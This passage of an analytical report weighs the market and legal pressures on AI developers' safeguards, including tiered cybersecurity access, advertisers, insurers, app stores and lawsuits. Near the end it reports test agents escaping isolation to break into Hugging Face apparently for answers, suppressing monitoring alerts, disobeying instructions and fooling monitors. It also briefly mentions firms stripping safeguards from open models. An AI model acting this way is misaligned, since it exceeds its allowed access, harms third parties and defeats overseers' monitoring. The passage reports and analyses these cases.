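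OpenAI could reply that an institution, unlike an individual, can supervise its staff and pay for damage. That is a good reason to involve an institution before helping with dangerous viruses, but a weaker one for blocking harmless requests from someone studying diabetes, which is another complaint in the thread. An American doctoral student there suggests checking individuals yearly, based on their criminal record, academic documents and publications. This would probably admit most of the people complaining, but it would cost more per user.

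Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to Fable 5's hidden limit on help with AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that he proposed the reverse, barring the company with the best model from using it to develop frontier AI while allowing everyone else to do so. His proposal draws attention to the developer's own staff, the most privileged users of any model.

### Customers who won't show identification

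Some people would rather leave than prove who they are. After Anthropic closed Claude to minors, one Hacker News user wrote that they would cancel if asked for ID and "use an open model", according to The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026). That user barely used Claude any more, so Anthropic would have lost little. Another pointed out that showing ID would give the company their name and address, which it can't work out from their conversations.

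Privacy is a stronger objection to general age checks than to verification for security work, because a person who won't show Anthropic a passport can still use its ordinary models, including to review code and fix known flaws. Someone who refuses an age check can lose access to the product altogether. But data storage may still deter security professionals who handle clients' secrets. If a third of the security teams in the example refused to apply, the developer would lose 10 of the 30 it hoped to gain.

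### Stolen and shared accounts

Verifying a customer doesn't show who later uses the account, so both developers require tighter account security at the higher tiers. Anthropic asks for logins that resist phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords), devices the organisation controls, and background checks. From December 15, 2026, even Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived API keys, the codes that let software use a model and that thieves can copy. If an organisation exceeds its limit on users in the upper tiers, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses, and it forbids customers to resell or share Daybreak.

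Much of this verification depends on the customer's honesty, because an organisation applying to Anthropic only has to attest that it has the required controls. An employee with a valid login can also misuse the model from an approved device. Stored conversations may reveal the misuse, but perhaps only after the model has helped.

Anthropic can also reduce the risk by selling the model's results instead of access to the model. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, which is all many defenders need. Customers can't instruct Mythos directly, so they can't ask it for an exploit. A list of flaws would still help an attacker who scanned someone else's open-source code, so Anthropic also has to check that customers scan only their own.

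### Rivals that ask for nothing

An attacker who fails every check can still download an open-weight model. Bruce Schneier, a security expert quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), assumes that open-source models are less than a year behind Mythos and Fable, and that other companies' best models are only a few months behind. Companies such as Abliteration will remove the safeguards for the customer.

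Anthropic says tiers give defenders time to find and fix flaws before others get similar models. It doesn't claim they will keep these abilities secret permanently. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly people repair their software and whether those who need the time get access. Some defenders think they have already waited too long. Mark Lambert of ArmorCode, a security company in Anthropic's programme, said that attackers "have never waited for permission to use powerful AI", according to SecurityBrief.

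Open-weight rivals also reduce what a developer gains from its own safeguards. In the example, loosening for everyone cost the developer 50 from ordinary companies and brought in 30 from security teams, so L, its loss from being seen to loosen, was 20. Once attackers can get a similar model free, the developer's safeguards prevent less damage. If ordinary companies then withdrew only 20 and security teams still paid 25 extra for a model better than the free one, L would be −5, and the developer would gain by dropping the safeguard for everyone, even without tiers.

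### Does the pull disappear?

Selling a model in two tiers can give a developer a reason to keep the public version strict. Suppose the security teams would spend an extra 60 on a loose model instead of 30. A developer that couldn't check its customers would earn 110 by loosening the model for everyone and 100 by staying strict, so it would loosen. With two tiers, it would earn 154 if checks cost 5 and 2% of attackers passed them, so it would do better to keep the public version strict.

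With the original numbers, however, tiers cause a loosening that would not otherwise have happened. Loosening for everybody is unprofitable, with L at 20, so a developer with a single model keeps its safeguard. Loosening only for verified customers is profitable, because L is 1 + 5 − 30 = −24. The added loosening is good if the new users are mostly defenders whom the safeguard was blocking by mistake, and bad if the checks are poor.

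Outsiders can't easily tell which is happening, because only approved customers can test the looser model. This is close to separate observation, under which a developer can't sustain a compromise between two audiences. A developer could point to its strict public model, which anyone can test, while quietly widening what the looser one permits or approving more customers to use it.

Anthropic does publish what each tier allows and forbids, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* links to a public system card. Such disclosures matter because ordinary users might never have noticed Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research, which its system card revealed. Fortune reported that Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. But neither company's guide to its cybersecurity programme gives the number of applicants it has admitted, turned away or expelled.

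An outside tester with access to every tier could fill part of the gap. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, has already examined Fable 5's safeguards, but it would be better not to rely on CAISI alone, because other parts of the government want looser models for themselves. Developers could also repeat the test that gave 1.5%, 2% and 95%, using the same requests each time, and publish the results. If Daybreak Blue answered 40% of those requests next year, the results would show that it had become looser, even if its name and description stayed the same.

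## Advertisers, insurers, corporate customers and others who prefer restrictions

Advertisers, insurers and most corporate customers have little use for a model that complies with every request. They can lose money or at least look bad when an AI system misbehaves, so they have reason to push developers towards restrictions. Their influence depends on how much of the system's behaviour they can see and what they can withdraw from the developer.

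| Audience | What it can see | What it can withhold or impose | What it mostly wants to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | Public content and news reports | Advertising revenue | Offensive content near their brands |
| Insurers | Claims, lawsuits and customers' answers to questions | Cover | Large or unpredictable payouts |
| Corporate customers | How the model behaves in their own work | Contracts | Errors, data leaks and lawsuits |
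| App stores and payment companies | The app, and complaints about it | Distribution and payments | Sexual and illegal content |
| State attorneys general | Public promises, and documents they subpoena | Penalties and court orders | Harm to residents and deceptive claims |

### The advertisers who left X

The clearest case of advertisers punishing loose rules is the social network Twitter. Musk bought it in October 2022, renamed it X, relaxed its content rules and cut thousands of jobs. MediaPost took its figures for X's later advertising revenue from SpaceX's prospectus.

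| Year | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $4.5 billion |
| 2023 | $2.3 billion |
| 2024 | $1.73 billion |
| 2025 | $1.84 billion |

X earned 59% less from advertising in 2025 than in 2021. SpaceX attributed the 2024 drop to "the loss of advertising partners", according to Digiday's *X's advertiser base is beginning to resemble its pre-Musk era* (2026). X's revenue in Britain fell by 66% in 2023 and by another 58% in 2024, Fortune (2026) reported, leaving it at about a seventh of its 2022 level.

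Looser content rules can't explain all of these losses. Musk also swore at advertisers in public and told them to stay away, and X began selling an ad-free subscription, according to Engadget's *We just got our first real look*. The losses are better treated as an upper limit on what advertisers withdrew because of the rules.

Many advertisers have since come back. X's advertising chief said in January 2026 that 97 of its top 100 had returned. Outside data reported by Digiday partly support this, with Comcast, Amazon and Google among the ten biggest spenders in the United States this year. SpaceX and xAI, which Musk runs, were also among the ten. But advertisers spend much less on X than they used to. X's advertising revenue was $367 million between April and June 2026, compared with $1.08 billion in the same months of 2022.

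The January claim came during the scandal over Grok's sexualized images, so the scandal evidently didn't cause a second exodus as large as the first. Advertising revenue rose by 7% from the first quarter to the second, but it was still 14% lower than a year earlier. One analyst told Digiday that brands now use X mainly around big events, so the football World Cup, which began in June, may have hidden some damage.

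Advertisers also have less leverage over X than they had over Twitter. Advertising used to bring in most of Twitter's revenue. X now belongs to SpaceX, and the $367 million advertisers spent on X was about 5% of SpaceX's revenue for the quarter. If half of that spending disappeared, SpaceX would lose about 2.5% of its revenue. The income advertisers control, w, is now a small part of the sum that determines L, even if they dislike loose rules as much as ever.

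### Suing the advertisers

X also made it riskier for advertisers to act together when it sued the World Federation of Advertisers, accusing it and a group of brands of an illegal boycott. The Federation's initiative GARM set common standards for the content that advertisements should avoid. Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026) reports that the Federation and X settled in July 2026. TechSpot's *X settles with advertising group after accusing it of coordinating a boycott* (2026) quotes their joint statement, which said that the agreement "resets the relationship" between them.

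A federal judge in Texas had dismissed X's case against the brands, and X asked an appeals court to revive it against companies including Mars, Nestlé and Lego (Law360's *X Corp. Asks 5th Circ To Revive Advertiser Boycott Suit*). In August the US Justice Department sided with X against ten advertisers (MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*, 2026). The brands replied that X had simply lost customers to competitors (Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*).

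An advertiser can still decide by itself to stop buying ads. But a single brand's departure hardly matters to a company of SpaceX's size, and if the appeal succeeds, brands will have to be careful about agreeing on shared standards. Even if the appeal fails, the brands have spent years in court over a decision not to buy ads. They can also see from the Justice Department's support which side this administration is on.

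### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI recently gained advertisers as an audience by selling ads in ChatGPT. Digiday reported that Britain had become the fifth market where companies could use OpenAI's system for buying ads. When OpenAI announced the business in January 2026, it said it would not show ads to users it believed were under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics.

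Those rules restrict where advertisements appear but not what ChatGPT may say in conversations without them. On X, anyone can take a screenshot of a brand's advertisement beside a racist post, whereas most conversations with a chatbot are private. A developer could therefore loosen a content rule and keep advertisers happy by showing no advertisements in the affected conversations. Advertisers would probably object only if the change drew enough publicity to embarrass them anyway, as "adult mode" might have done.

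### What insurers are excluding

Businesses buy liability insurance to pay for lawsuits over harms such as injuries, property damage and libel. Many existing policies don't mention AI, so they may cover AI-related claims by default, which the industry calls "silent" cover.

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has given them three ways to take generative AI out. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes these optional clauses:

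- The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI.
- A narrower one removes only personal and advertising injury.
- A third removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers finished products and completed work.

Verisk's three new general liability exclusions for generative AI are dated January 2026. They apply to any machine-learning system that can create text, images, audio, video or code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

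The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with an exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose cover merely because someone alleged that AI was involved. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions this year. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG have all sought them, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of requests.

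Insurers that have permission to use an AI exclusion don't necessarily use it. AIG said it had no current plans to apply the one it had filed. In July a Verisk executive who helped write the standard clauses didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most policies still didn't mention AI in September. A month later the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

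A grid reproduced by CSIS makes insurers' retreat from AI risks look more advanced than it is. The grid covers 14 risks and eight kinds of policy, and 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded, but a company needs only one of its policies to cover a given risk. Cyber insurance still covers privacy breaches involving AI, for example, so it matters little that the other seven kinds of policy don't.

A wide exclusion does little to make developers careful because, under a definition like Verisk's, it applies equally to models with excellent safeguards and models with none. An insurer that has excluded AI pays nothing whichever model its customer uses, so its reaction to a loosening, r, is zero. The customer bears the loss instead, and so has a better reason to choose a safe model.

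### Policies with conditions

Insurers would have more influence if they covered AI and charged according to the risk. A few have started to offer cover with conditions:

- Munich Re and its customer agree on a level of accuracy for a particular AI system, and the policy pays if the system falls below it.
- Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a company governs its AI before they will cover it.
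- Armilla covers underperformance, false answers and breaches of regulations, for up to $25 million per customer.
- AXA XL covers some AI risks for companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not for those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

These policies are still small, and they mostly reward a company for managing its own use of AI well. To affect a developer's L, an insurer would also have to charge more when the underlying model had weaker safeguards. That is difficult now because underwriters often can't tell which model a customer is running, let alone whether the controls the customer describes exist.

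Insurance has made other industries safer. In 1959, American car insurers founded an institute whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades, and fire insurers helped create modern building codes. In each case, insurers could measure the danger. Insurers did worse with computer security. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and may have financed ransomware by reimbursing ransom payments.

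Insurers also contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. According to the OECD essay *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, some of them guaranteed complex mortgage products they couldn't properly assess, which made those products more attractive to investors. Insurers can therefore fail as the rating agencies did, by endorsing something they don't understand. The essay argues that insurers should require good risk management instead of excluding AI from coverage outright.

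Restricting access to a model can make it harder to insure. When Anthropic limited who could use Mythos, underwriters couldn't examine what it could do. The insurance broker Gallagher Re complained in June that insurers have to "price uncertainty rather than risk" when developers restrict their models. An insurer might then charge more for a risk that the restriction had reduced. Developers could fix this by giving insurers' experts the same access they give verified security teams.

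### What corporate customers pay for

A company whose insurer won't cover AI must bear any loss itself or persuade the developer to share it. Developers agree to share very little in their standard contracts. OpenAI limits its total liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms, according to CSIS. If a company paid $2 million a year under such a contract for a model that screens job applicants, and rejected applicants won $50 million for discrimination, the company could recover at most $2 million from the developer.

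Copyright is the main exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all protect customers against claims that using their AI infringed someone's intellectual property. This protection does not cover wrongful death, defamation, discrimination or cyberattacks.

The copyright terms suggest that corporate customers can win a concession when they all fear the same lawsuit. It is less clear why they haven't won others. CSIS blames their weak bargaining position, since only a few developers sell the best models and large companies routinely accept terms they would refuse from any other kind of supplier. If CSIS is right, these customers would also struggle to make a developer keep its safeguards by threatening to leave.

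Companies worry about AI. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for cover against AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But respondents weren't committing to buy anything, and an insurers' think tank has an interest in finding demand for insurance. The answers also concern the companies' own losses, so a retailer that wants protection in case its chatbot invents a refund policy may have no view on what information the same developer's model gives other people about viruses.

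Reliability and safety do overlap, however. The same failure to follow instructions that is a nuisance in an office is dangerous in a cybersecurity test, so companies that pay for obedient models are also paying for some safety. The overlap is smallest for misuse safeguards, because a model that follows its users' instructions perfectly can still help an attacker.

Market share doesn't easily show whether customers choose a developer for its caution or for the quality of its models, because the same developer may offer both. Claude, for example, is far more popular with American consumers for coding than for other tasks. If most of them chose it because they trusted Anthropic's caution, its share would probably be more even across tasks. Programmers seem to use Claude because it is good at programming, and companies may well choose models for the same reason.

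Corporate customers can also punish a developer for being strict. Fear of the government's reaction was enough to make customers nervous about Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon, even if they had no objection to its use limits. Many companies want a developer that avoids trouble, which favours restrictions only when looseness causes the trouble.

### App stores and payment companies

Apple and Google run the app stores where most people get chatbots for their phones. SpaceX warned investors that these stores could suspend or remove its apps if it broke their rules, including those on content. It also listed payment processors among the partners that impose contractual requirements, and wrote that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes might limit its ability to sell through "certain partners".

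A store or payment company can cut off much of a product's income within a day. Visa and Mastercard did roughly this to the pornography site Pornhub in December 2020, after reports of illegal videos. Within days the site had deleted most of its videos.

App stores don't always use their power to remove apps. Apple kept distributing Grok during the image scandal. Stores take a commission on many subscriptions, and removing a popular app annoys its users, so stores have more reason to be patient with large developers than with small ones. Apple may have influenced xAI privately, since xAI did restrict Grok's image tools in stages. But regulators were pressing for the same changes, so the effect of any private warning from Apple is hard to separate from the effect of that pressure.

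App stores probably put steady but modest pressure on developers to restrict content, because the stores can see what an app shows people and developers know the rules in advance. The stores have much less reason to notice how a developer tests its next model, or what the Department of War may do with the current one.

### Lawsuits

Litigation is a large part of what insurers and corporate customers fear. The cumulative number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025, according to figures from CSIS. In a study cited by Insurance Journal, the largest categories were patents (11.9%), copyright (11.2%) and personal injury (10.2%), which here mainly means invasions of privacy and misuse of personal data.

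Many of these lawsuits would give a developer no reason to keep any of the four kinds of restriction. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright dispute, and a stricter safeguard against cyberattacks would not have reduced that amount. Other lawsuits concern how models behave. For example, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI.

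States have begun to sue too. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, and called it the first such case by a state. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the company concealed "serious risks" and suppressed internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. The complaint has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Florida's attorney general is a Republican, so opposition to loosely restricted chatbots isn't confined to one party.

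California's lawsuit of November 16, which goes further into a developer's internal conduct, concerns the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. The agents were supposed to be in an isolated test, but they reached the internet and broke into the site, apparently to find the answers, and accessed five customer datasets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

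Bonta makes two main arguments. One is that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive, because it was developing models that disobeyed instructions and tried to fool their monitors. The other is that developing such models without adequate safeguards endangers critical infrastructure and the public, which makes OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesman as saying that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem every major developer has found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

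California wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the state's unfair competition law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). How much OpenAI could lose therefore depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests.

| If the court counted | Violations | Penalty for two defendants |
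|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each of a million users who saw a misleading promise | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The first penalty would be too small to matter much to OpenAI, but the second would be more than three times Anthropic's copyright settlement. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. A court order to change how OpenAI works could delay its models, which could cost it more than either penalty.

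The lawsuit may affect how much developers disclose. Bonta used OpenAI's own publications against it, including a report that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and other developers might conclude that they should publish less. But the state could also use OpenAI's silence against it, since the complaint says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80-odd incidents. Developers have good reason to disclose early if they expect a subpoena, but also to keep quiet if they think nobody will investigate.

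### Rare catastrophes and near misses

A developer that weakens its protections against a rare disaster may never show an advertiser an offensive image or cost an insurer a claim. For insurers, the problem is partly mathematical. If an accident with harm H has probability p in a given year, and the policy pays at most M, the insurer's average cost is

p × (the smaller of H and M).

OpenAI's insurance for emerging AI risks reportedly pays up to $300 million. The accidents in this table are invented.

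| Accident | Chance per year | Harm | Average harm per year | Average cost to insurer per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | $20 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Catastrophic | 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million | $0.3 million |

A safeguard that halved the chance of the ordinary accident would save the insurer $1 million a year. One that halved the chance of the catastrophe would save the insurer only $150,000 a year, although it would prevent 50 times as much harm on average. An insurer that set its prices accurately would therefore give the developer a much bigger discount for the safeguard that prevents less harm.

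The developer still has to pay for harm above its insurance limit. In this respect, it may be better that the leading developers can't buy much insurance, because they keep more of their own risk. But no company can pay more than it has, so the developer, like the insurer, has no financial incentive to prevent losses beyond the most it could pay.

The US government has filled a similar gap since 1957 by backing up private insurance for nuclear accidents. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must, partly because insurers would then examine the companies' safety. CSIS proposes a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses. This could undermine Bengio's aim, because insurers and developers would have even less reason to prevent the worst losses if the government paid for them without charging reckless developers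 more.

There is decent evidence that these audiences think about catastrophes. Insurers worry that a single fault in a popular model could cause thousands of claims at once, which is a major reason why so little cover is available. Eleven days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, but such exclusions protect only the insurers.

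California's lawsuit is the best evidence that somebody will punish a developer for carelessness about severe risks before a disaster happens. The damage in July was limited, and the state sued largely over what models like these could do next. It also treated OpenAI's safety promises as claims that a court could test. L now includes a real chance of penalties for a developer that breaks a safety commitment while still advertising it.

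The deception argument works less well against a developer that weakens a commitment openly. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pledge to pause, so it would be hard to accuse the company of misleading anyone about the pledge afterwards. Developers may therefore respond to a law against deception by promising less. The public nuisance argument avoids this problem because it concerns dangerous conduct, whatever the developer has promised, but no court has yet accepted it against OpenAI.

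Near misses are the main way outsiders learn that a developer's protections against rare disasters are weak. But even the victim of a near miss can struggle to find out what happened. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when the agents broke in, so it had little leverage. It asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. By September, OpenAI had agreed to neither.
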